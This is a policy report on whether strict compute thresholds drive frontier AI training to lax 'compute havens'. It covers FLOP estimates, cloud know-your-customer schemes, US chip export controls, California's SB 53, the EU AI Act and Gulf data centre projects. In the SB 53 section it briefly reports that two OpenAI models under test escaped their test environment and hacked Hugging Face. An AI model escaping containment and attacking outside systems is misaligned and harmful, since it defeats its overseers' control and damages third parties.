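# Will strict compute rules push frontier AI training into "compute havens"?

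## Compute thresholds and the argument over havens

Training a large AI model takes a huge number of arithmetic operations, and some governments use that number to decide which models to regulate. Compute means the computing power used to train or run a model, and also the hardware that supplies it. A compute threshold is the number of operations above which a law sets requirements for a model or its developer. The European Union has set a threshold of 10^25 operations and California one of 10^26, and developers above these thresholds have safety and reporting duties that smaller developers do not.

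The thresholds target frontier training runs, which use about as much compute as the largest runs of their time. Critics warn that strict rules will drive these runs to "compute havens", places with lax AI rules and enough chips and power to host them. Moving there would be regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging or moving an activity so that weaker rules apply to it. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, and their co-authors have developed the main reply since 2023. They argue that governments can stop havens from forming by acting through the supply of advanced chips and the companies that rent out computing power.

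Developers also go abroad to get chips that export controls keep them from getting at home, which has little to do with AI rules. Export controls require a government licence before certain goods or technology may go to certain countries or users, and the United States has used them to limit China's access to advanced AI chips. A Chinese company that rents those chips in Malaysia may have no objection to Chinese AI regulation, and loosening a compute threshold in the EU or California would not change its plans.

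### Measuring a training run, and a chip

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For today's language models a short formula gives a good estimate of the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

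6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU line and well under half of California's.

An outsider can reach a similar figure from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Multiplying by the number of chips and the share of their top speed that they reach gives the size of the run. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 10^26 operations would occupy about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. The H100's rated speed suggests a number nearer 40,000, but either number of chips would fill a very large data centre.

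Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. Compute is easy to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it is a crude proxy for danger, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability.

Export controls use a different number, which rates the chip regardless of its use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, calls it total processing performance (TPP). It is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The TPP is the same for 16-bit numbers, because they are twice as long and the chip runs half as fast on them.

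### Why havens might form

A training run does not have to be near its developer or its users. Engineers can control it from another continent and copy the finished model home. A small country that offers light rules and cheap power gains investment, while any harm from the model may occur elsewhere. Once one country makes this offer, its neighbours have a reason to match it.

Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, gives this argument its best-known comparisons. Offshore finance lets a rich owner stack companies and trusts across half a dozen jurisdictions until no tax authority can reach the money. Nussbaum, a security scholar at the University at Albany, expects AI companies to do the same with models, data and data centres. He also cites shipping. Panama and Liberia register a disproportionate share of the world's large ships, whose owners run them from elsewhere and use these "flags of convenience"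 to avoid costly safety, tax and labour rules. Nussbaum reasons that if this works for huge objects that anyone can track, software should be even harder to regulate. He adds that American states already compete like this, Delaware for incorporations and South Dakota for trusts.

Companies make the argument too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises the argument, reports that OpenAI warned that regulatory arbitrage will push AI development towards countries with minimal oversight. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that tight restrictions on access to finished models would send demand to offshore providers.

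The comparisons fit frontier training less well than they fit AI in general. A shipowner can change flag by filing papers, without the ship ever visiting Panama. A compute haven would need tens of thousands of chips on site and enough power to run them. Nussbaum's main example is a firm that uses an unprotected text generator to sway a neighbouring country's election. Compute thresholds, however, are aimed at large firms. Nussbaum grants that these firms have the most effective systems and much to lose, and he expects the trouble to come as models get smaller and spread.

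A compute haven can form only if three conditions hold at once. One is that obeying the rule must be more burdensome than moving. As Heim and Koessler note, training compute rises with a developer's spending, so a threshold puts its burden on the firms best able to bear it. These firms would have little reason to relocate such a large training run to avoid paperwork and safety tests, but they might have good reason to do so to avoid a ban or a licence that took a year to obtain.

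For a haven to attract developers, moving a training run there must also free them from the rule. It does if the rule applies to the data center where the run takes place, but not if it applies to the company or to the sale of the finished model.

The new place must have chips, electricity and permission. Exporting advanced chips often requires a licence, so permission may have to come from a foreign government as well as from the host.

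### Chips and clouds as points of control

The GovAI answer focuses on the hardware a haven would need, which very few companies can supply. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) reports that Nvidia leads the design of AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan dominates their manufacture, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. A government with authority over one of these firms can keep new chips from a would-be haven.

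The chips have also ended up in few places. In October 2023 Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted the sites, or "cloud regions", where six large American and Chinese companies rented out computing power:

| Location | Regions with AI chips | Regions with the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 27 | 0 |
| United States | 22 | 8 |
| Netherlands | 2 | 1 |
| Malaysia | 1 | 0 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 0 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0 | 0 |
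| World | 101 | 9 |

The H100 was then the best chip for training. The census left out private clusters and Google's own chips, and did not show how many chips each site held. It is also three years old, and there has been a lot of construction in the Gulf and Southeast Asia since then. Jimmy Goodrich, a guest on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, also said that most of the large training systems were in the United States.

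Large clusters are also hard to hide. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, describes compute as detectable and excludable: inspectors can find it and governments can withhold it, neither of which is easy with data or algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that governments could rule out secret dangerous projects if they could account for nearly all AI chips and confirm that the chips were doing something harmless. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) questions how long compute will stay detectable and excludable, since start-ups have trained models across continents over the internet, though only up to about 10 billion parameters, a fortieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

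Withholding chips is an inflexible tool because nobody can recall a chip after export. A compute provider, which rents out computing power from its data centres, can cut off a customer within hours. Egan and Heim (2023) based their proposal on that difference in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules come from banking, where they require banks to identify their clients and report suspicious ones.

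The scheme begins with a threshold, which Egan and Heim proposed setting at the amount of compute used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4. Providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert those hours into operations without looking at a customer's code or data. They would get a warning when a customer reached 50% and then 80% of the threshold, and would cut off any customer who reached it without having been checked.

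Customers who planned to exceed the threshold would have to name their directors and beneficial owners, the people who control the company, and state the compute's general purpose. Providers would check the answers against public registries, watch for use that did not match the stated purpose, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. They would also share information, because a customer could split one large run among several providers, much as money launderers split deposits to stay under $10,000.

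A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and punish providers who ignored it. Egan and Heim take enforcement seriously because American banks largely disregarded their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. The government would then bring in other countries, first through diplomacy and, as a last resort, by threatening to withhold chips. It would also review the threshold regularly as training methods changed.

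The scheme would let the government see who was training frontier models. It would also close a gap in export controls, which at the time let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy.

*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues, widened the provider's job to four roles. As securers, providers protect models from theft. As record keepers, they store information on who used how much compute. As verifiers, they check a customer's identity and claims, such as whether a job is one large training run or several small ones. As enforcers, they restrict or cut off customers who break the rules. The paper rates record keeping and cutting off accounts as highly feasible with existing tools. Providers could not check what data went into a model without seeing the customer's data or code. The paper also acknowledges a gap in the plan. Google is its own provider, and OpenAI and Anthropic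 had close financial ties to theirs, so developers and providers had reason to collude on false reports.

Both papers accept much of the haven argument. Egan and Heim warn that a country acting alone could push some customers towards lighter regimes. Heim and colleagues extend this warning to providers, noting that large providers already have data centres in many countries and that customers can use them from anywhere. They expect some governments to court this business, as Ireland courted companies with low corporate taxes. Preventing havens therefore requires more than provider oversight in one country. Either many countries must adopt such oversight, or there must be control over where the chips go.

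Even the one-country version has not become law in the United States. The Commerce Department proposed a KYC rule for cloud services in January 2024. As Allison and Triolo (2024) explain in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, American providers and their resellers would have had to identify foreign customers and report any who trained very large models, including the expected compute and dates of the run. The rule would have had wide reach because three American companies then held about two-thirds of the world market for rented infrastructure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called such requirements costly and ineffective, and a group of French experts warned President Macron that the plan could entrench American dominance. Allison and Triolo expected a final rule by the end of 2024. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the AI reporting duty in January 2025.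 The AI policy database AGORA, whose entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* relies on a March 2025 copy of the text, still lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. A separate November 2026 rule on remote access to chips covers Chinese customers.

### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed that, to get wide adoption, a new International AI Organization should certify countries and leave the supervision of individual firms to national regulators. To be certified, a country would need adequate rules and the capacity to enforce them. The paper's sample standards include licences for models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. These data centres could not serve unlicensed developers.

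Certified countries would use trade to put pressure on the others. They would refuse imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. If they did both, a developer that moved to a haven would lose customers and the hardware it needs for training, so moving would not let it escape the rules. Aviation already works roughly this way, since US regulators can bar a country's airlines if its government falls short of international safety standards. Trager and colleagues would also make these trade bans a condition of certification, so that governments would not have to find the political will to punish each defector. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack, 2023) suggests that a few major states could start the regime and draw in the rest.

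The main objection is that the plan depends on the states that control the chips. If the United States stays out, or sells to uncertified countries anyway, the export half of the plan fails, and Trager and colleagues concede that the stronger version of the agreement could unravel if a key market left. They also admit that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear weapons. Heim and colleagues, who support a similar "club" with chips as the reward for joining, warn that it could damage the American chip industry and would work only while the United States and its allies kept their lead. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues that the borrowed designs themselves may not suit AI, because its risks spread more widely and have less clear boundaries.

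A later proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), answers part of the objection. It would reserve the latest chips for countries that join a common regime of compute thresholds. Countries without chips would then have a strong reason to sign, but the United States would have no new reason to refuse willing buyers.

The US government has tried parts of the idea. When the Commerce Department opened a fast-track export programme to foreign data centres that met security conditions, the policy researcher Tim Fist told Transformer, an AI news site, that such deals could grow into a "chips-for-peace-style" multilateral regime. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers (Rhodium Group, *Silent Saboteurs*), went further, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. In March 2026 the Commerce Department also withdrew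 a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

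## California and the European Union: where rules follow the market

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that critics said would drive AI companies out of the state. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these (training it further, usually on specialised data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*). Developers would have had to test these models for catastrophic risks before release and be able to shut them down. At the end of that year, no known model had crossed 10^26 operations.

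OpenAI (2024) wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. The company also cited Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or keep their models off the California market. OpenAI did not say that it would leave the state. It opposed the bill because it wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models instead of the states, so it had an obvious reason to predict departures.

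Wiener answered the same day in a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024). He pointed out that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so one could not avoid it by locating elsewhere. He added that the tech industry had made the same prediction about the state's data privacy law and that it never came true.

His answer holds for a company that moves its headquarters or training to Texas but keeps selling in California. It does not rule out Lofgren's other possibility, that companies would stop releasing models in California. But a company that did so would lose its customers in a state whose economy is larger than most countries'.

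Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so we don't know which developers, if any, would have left California because of it. Newsom (2024) questioned in *SB 1047 Veto Message* whether regulation should be based on cost and computation, and warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public false confidence.

### SB 53 after a year

Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and drops the cost test. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets two levels of duties. Any developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A developer that also had more than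 $500 million in revenue the year before must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* cites an estimate by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost $70 million to $100 million. By that estimate, the maximum fine for one violation is about 1% to 1.4% of the cost of the smallest run the law covers. SB 53 also gives California no power to license a training run or block a release.

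Moving would not remove even these duties. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, regardless of where the company's headquarters or chips are. Much of the training already happens outside California. OpenAI uses a large site in Abilene, Texas, and xAI built its main one in Memphis, Tennessee, both largely for the power supply.

There is no public report of a frontier developer moving its headquarters or its training because of SB 53. OpenAI has even asked for a stronger law. In July 2026, two models it was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure rules, and that in August OpenAI asked the state to extend them to models still in training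 or evaluation. Most of the law's definitions of a critical incident require death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener called the gap a mistake.

This is good evidence that SB 53 puts little burden on developers, but weak evidence about stricter laws. OpenAI also needed to repair its reputation when it made the request.

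Other states have copied California instead of undercutting it. New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that also rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's SB 53 as the inspiration for both laws. The federal government poses a greater threat to these laws. President Trump has issued an executive order discouraging state regulation of AI, and his administration wants a single national policy, as Broadband Breakfast reports in *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). A company that dislikes a state's AI law would gain more from lobbying for a federal law that overrides it than from moving to another state.

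### The EU AI Act and what companies have kept out of Europe

The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", though the developer can contest this. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above this threshold at the end of 2024.

Under Article 2, the Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. According to the Act's preamble, the company must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, even if it trained the model in a country with different copyright rules. A developer that moved a training run from France to the Gulf and then sold the model in France would therefore have the same duties as before.

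Developers of models with systemic risk must notify the European Commission, test the models (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to show that they comply. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, and models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that would be $600 million, far more than California can impose. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market. As of December 2026, the Commission has had these powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how firmly it will use them.

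No frontier developer is publicly known to have moved a training run out of Europe because of the Act. OpenAI came closest to threatening to leave, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2023 that the company would try to comply with the planned law but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. He withdrew the remark within days, and OpenAI later signed the Code of Practice. Mistral, the best-known European developer, also signed it and has kept its headquarters in Paris.

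Most frontier training never took place in Europe. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in Microsoft data centres in Iowa and finished in 2022, two years before the Act came into force. In the October 2023 census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, eight of the nine cloud regions that offered the H100 were in the United States. American developers had their money, staff and chips at home before the EU had chosen a threshold. The Act could still have discouraged someone from starting a large run in Europe, and there would be no record of a run that never started. But the Act would still have applied to a developer that trained elsewhere, unless it also gave up European customers.

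Companies have, however, delayed products in Europe or kept them out:

| Company | What it held back | The reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2023 | Its chatbot Bard, for about four months | Talks with regulators, after Ireland's data protection authority asked for more information |
| Apple, 2024 | Its Apple Intelligence features, on iPhones until spring 2025 | The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires large platforms to work with rivals' products |
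| Meta, 2024 | Its models that handle images as well as text | An "unpredictable" regulatory environment, at a time when EU privacy regulators were questioning its use of people's posts for training |

None of these companies blamed the compute threshold, and all three decisions came before its duties began. The decisions show that companies will withhold a product when European law worries them enough, but not that they will move training. The companies kept the same models in the same data centres, and European users had to wait.

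### The Brussels effect and its critics

Legal scholars disagree about what companies do when a large market sets strict rules. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in her 2020 book *The Brussels Effect* that they often follow those rules everywhere, because the EU market is too valuable to leave and making a separate version for it often costs more than applying the EU's rules to every customer. Other governments may then copy the rules, sometimes because their own companies, which already comply, ask them to. In 2022, before the EU's AI Act had a compute threshold, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expected at least parts of the Act to have this effect.

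Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold are more doubtful, and think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term. They model regulation as a game in which a government sets a rule, companies comply, evade it or leave the market, and the government decides whether to pursue the evaders. Governments also compete for investment, and companies play them off against each other. The three scholars expect "strategic fragmentation", in which each government insists on its own rules where they matter most to it and cooperates only where it benefits from doing so. They also say the Trump administration's deregulation may invite companies to shift operations to the United States.

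Whether an EU rule spreads abroad depends on how easily a company can treat Europe separately, and for AI that varies by rule. Training a second frontier model just for Europe would be very expensive, so a developer that tests a model or protects it from theft to satisfy the EU does so for all its users. But the developer can easily switch off a chatbot for European users. So rules about how companies build and test models are likely to spread, while rules about particular features are more likely to delay releases in Europe.

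Events so far fit this division. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, asked California to treat companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice as complying with state law. This is the mechanism Bradford describes, in which a company that has accepted EU rules presses another government to recognize them. California's SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting, but not compliance with the EU's code. Meta refused to sign the code. The delayed products fit Lancieri and colleagues' account better, since the companies that delayed them chose to miss part of a market for a while.

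Neither case shows companies moving operations to a laxer country, which Lancieri and colleagues thought possible. Their point about governments competing has more support. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after strong opposition from industry, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, though not the duties for large models. Companies can win weaker rules by warning that they might leave, so the threat can have an effect even if no company leaves.

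### Falling below a threshold without moving

A developer can also stay under a compute threshold by training more efficiently. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would take only 10^25 a little over two years later.

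Frontier developers seldom use these savings to stay under a threshold, because they are competing to build the best model and can use the savings to improve it. A company a year or two behind benefits more, because it can match an older frontier model without taking on the original developer's duties.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how much training compute particular techniques save:

| Technique | Saving in training compute |
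|---|---|
| Using an existing model to help train a new one | Up to about 10 times |
| Enlarging a trained model and continuing to train it | 20–76% |
| Using 100 to 1,000 times more compute to run the model | About 100 times |
| The same for mathematics and coding, with 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

They caution that the estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure these savings.

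The last two rows describe a shift from training a model to running it (inference). A model can often give a better answer if it works through a problem at length or makes many attempts. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that this weakens laws based on training compute, because a model could gain abilities that the training total does not reflect. But a developer pays for training once and for inference with every answer. A company with hundreds of millions of users would soon spend more on the extra inference than it had saved on training, while a company that needed a few very good answers might find the trade worthwhile.

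Harned describes a gap specific to the EU. A company could train a large "teacher" model, never offer it in Europe, and use it to train a smaller "student" that stays below 10^25 operations. The Act would cover only the student, because the teacher never reached the European market. SB 53 would still cover the teacher if it was above California's threshold, because that law applies to anyone who has trained such a model, whether or not they sell it.

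Lawmakers have closed some of these gaps. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward, which developers use heavily to teach models to reason) towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. The EU Act's preamble counts fine-tuning and the compute used to generate artificial training data, though it does not mention the compute used to train the model that generates the data. Pistillo and Villalobos would also adjust the total for model reuse, model expansion and extra inference.

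The EU can also act without a new law. Article 51 allows the Commission to revise the threshold as technology changes, and to designate a model below it as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, using evidence such as benchmark results. This solves much of the efficiency problem if the Commission has enough staff to find such models. Caputo doubts that it can find them if many more companies reach the frontier, and expects officials to rely on the 10^25 line in practice. In California, only the legislature can change the definitions, although the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from January 2027. Until the legislature changes them, a model below 10^26 stays outside the law however capable it is.

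Splitting a training run among sites connected by the internet doesn't reduce the total number of operations, so the legal duties stay the same, but it could make the run harder to find. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a modelling study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that large runs of this kind are feasible, at a cost that rises steeply with scale. The largest public example, Covenant-72B (2026), is still far from the frontier. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took roughly 5 × 10^23 operations, a twentieth of the EU threshold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25, about 140 times as many.

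### Bills that would let Washington block a model

SB 53 and the EU Act mostly require developers to test their models and report what they find. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals then before the US Congress that would go further: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the government to require limits on how fast capabilities grow. In California, the attorney general and a state senator have introduced a bill that would also slow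 development, through what CBS News calls "speed limits" (*California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026).

These powers would give developers a stronger motive to leave than today's duties do. A developer that trained abroad would still need approval to release its model to American customers, but it could avoid a limit on how fast it may improve its models. It could gain a lead by training somewhere the limit did not apply and using the model there for its own research. It would need a great many advanced chips, and the Commerce Department, which would house the new regulator, already decides which countries may import them.

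## The Gulf states: cheap power and American licences

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia come closer than most countries to the critics' picture of a compute haven. They have money, land and energy, and neither has written a compute threshold into law. But they make no advanced chips, and they need American permission to import them in large numbers. In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have set how many chips almost every country could have.

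### The AI Diffusion Rule

The rule sorted countries into three tiers, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes in *The AI Diffusion Framework*:

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 close allies and chip-making partners, such as Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No limit |
| 2 | Most of the world, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, Israel, Switzerland and Poland | A national cap |
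| 3 | Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran | None |

The cap for each middle-tier country was 790 million TPP through the end of 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap works out as follows:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

CSIS gives the exact number as 49,901. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count towards it. A company from a middle-tier country could also apply for its own, larger allowance, which would have reached about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. To qualify, it had to meet strict security standards and cut its supply ties with China.

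American cloud companies could build abroad under a single authorisation, but they had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States, at least three-quarters in the top tier as a whole, and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. They also had to notify the government when someone used their chips to train an advanced model.

The rule was meant to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which it defined as a training run of 10^26 operations, the same number as California's threshold. At first the cap alone would not quite have kept them that far behind. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of that size takes 60,000 H100s for 90 days, so a country that put its whole allowance in one data centre could have finished one in 108 days. But the cap would have stayed the same until 2028 while frontier runs kept growing.

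Supporters wanted to keep frontier training in the United States and countries it trusted, and to reduce the number of spare chips in places where they might be sent on to China. The limits on American companies would have changed little at first, because more than half of the world's AI data centre capacity was already in the United States and more than three-quarters was in top-tier countries.

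CSIS thought the rule might backfire. It offended Poland and the Baltic states, NATO members that had strongly supported American policy on Ukraine. It also threatened sales, since Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have put the company over the 7% limit. Countries that resented the cap might have turned to Chinese suppliers or built on freely available Chinese models, although CSIS judged that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term. The UAE, however, stood to gain, because it already needed a licence for every purchase and the rule would have given it a predictable allowance.

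BIS never enforced the rule. It announced the withdrawal in May 2025 and formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, as part of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

### Promised and delivered

The withdrawal came just before President Trump visited the Gulf. During his visit, American companies announced several very large projects, the biggest of which was a campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of data centres. G42, a state-backed Emirati AI company, is building the first part, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In return for chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, said the UAE would pay for AI infrastructure in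 the United States at least as large as its own, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025). Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, spoke of 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years.

The chips came much more slowly. Older rules still required American approval for every sale to either country, and Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) describes months of delay inside the US government. In November 2025 the Commerce Department licensed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each, enough to use about 100 megawatts of power in each country. G42 had wanted 100,000 a year. Humain received some of its chips that December, and the UAE announced its first shipment in May 2026.

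The buildings are also at an early stage. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the first two were complete, with room for 200 megawatts. A finished building may still lack chips, however. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that the full 1,000 megawatts will be ready in early 2028. In Saudi Arabia, systems with chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, were running by August, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The table includes OpenAI's Texas site for comparison, as described in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

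| Project | Planned | Built by late 2026 | Owner of the chips | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5,000 MW, including 1,000 MW for Stargate UAE | Buildings for 200 MW | Probably G42 | OpenAI (Stargate UAE) |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | 1,900 MW by 2030, later more than 6,000 MW | Some Nvidia and AMD systems | Humain | Humain's customers at home and abroad |
| Abilene, Texas | Already operating | 824 MW | Oracle | OpenAI |

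All the data centres operating in the UAE in 2026, including those with no AI chips, had a combined capacity of 476 megawatts, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026). That is only slightly more than half the capacity of the Abilene site.

Humain's newer deals show the same gap between plans and chips. In October, Humain announced another 84 megawatts with Nvidia, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). In November, it signed loans worth up to $667 million. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) calculates that the loans would buy chips for about 25 megawatts and grid connections for up to 1,000.

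### What Washington asked for

The licences of November 2025 came with security and reporting requirements. In July 2026 BIS replaced this system for the UAE with a list of approved buyers, set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). UAE government agencies, two Emirati AI companies and certain American companies can now import advanced chips without a licence. The Emirati companies are G42 and its cloud business, Core42, and the American companies include Amazon, Apple and xAI (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). All other buyers in the UAE still need a licence, as do buyers in Saudi Arabia.

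G42's access still has conditions, so Just Security overstates it by calling it "near-unfettered". A shipment needs no licence only if every end user is on the list. G42 and Core42 must also become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their status. The rule does not define what becoming a US company means, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out.

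Just Security made a better point, which was that the limits on Chinese customers' use of Gulf data centres were conditions of the old licences, so they disappeared for any buyer that no longer needed one. The November 2026 rule seems to close that gap by requiring a licence for chips going to any data centre, "wherever located", that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies. It belongs to a group of controls that the July rule expressly left in force, so it should apply to G42 too.

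These conditions concern China, theft and resale. None is known to require safety tests for a model trained in Abu Dhabi, or even a report that it was trained. The Diffusion Rule would have required American cloud companies to report such training runs, but it was withdrawn. The United States still has a great deal of power over who gets chips in the Gulf, but it has not used that power to regulate what approved American developers do with them.

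### Mostly for running models

There is no public report of a developer training a frontier model in the Gulf. The companies behind Stargate UAE presented it as infrastructure for users within 2,000 miles, according to EnterpriseAM. That describes a site for running models rather than training them, since distance from users affects how quickly a chatbot answers but not training. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said Stargate UAE would be able to connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models.

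The Abu Dhabi hardware could be used to train models or run them. Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 megawatts will hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s. Heim and colleagues estimate that this many H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about three weeks. But OpenAI already has about four times as much compute in Abilene, so it has little reason to do its largest runs in Abu Dhabi.

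Emirati institutions train their own models, though not at the frontier. Researchers told DW (2026) that results from Jais, one of these models, were "surprisingly poor". Others said that K2 Think, a reasoning model from an Emirati university, performed worse than advertised. Saudi officials had begun to emphasise using AI over training new models even before the war with Iran.

### The war with Iran

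The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, and Iran responded by launching missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that marked Stargate UAE as a possible target.

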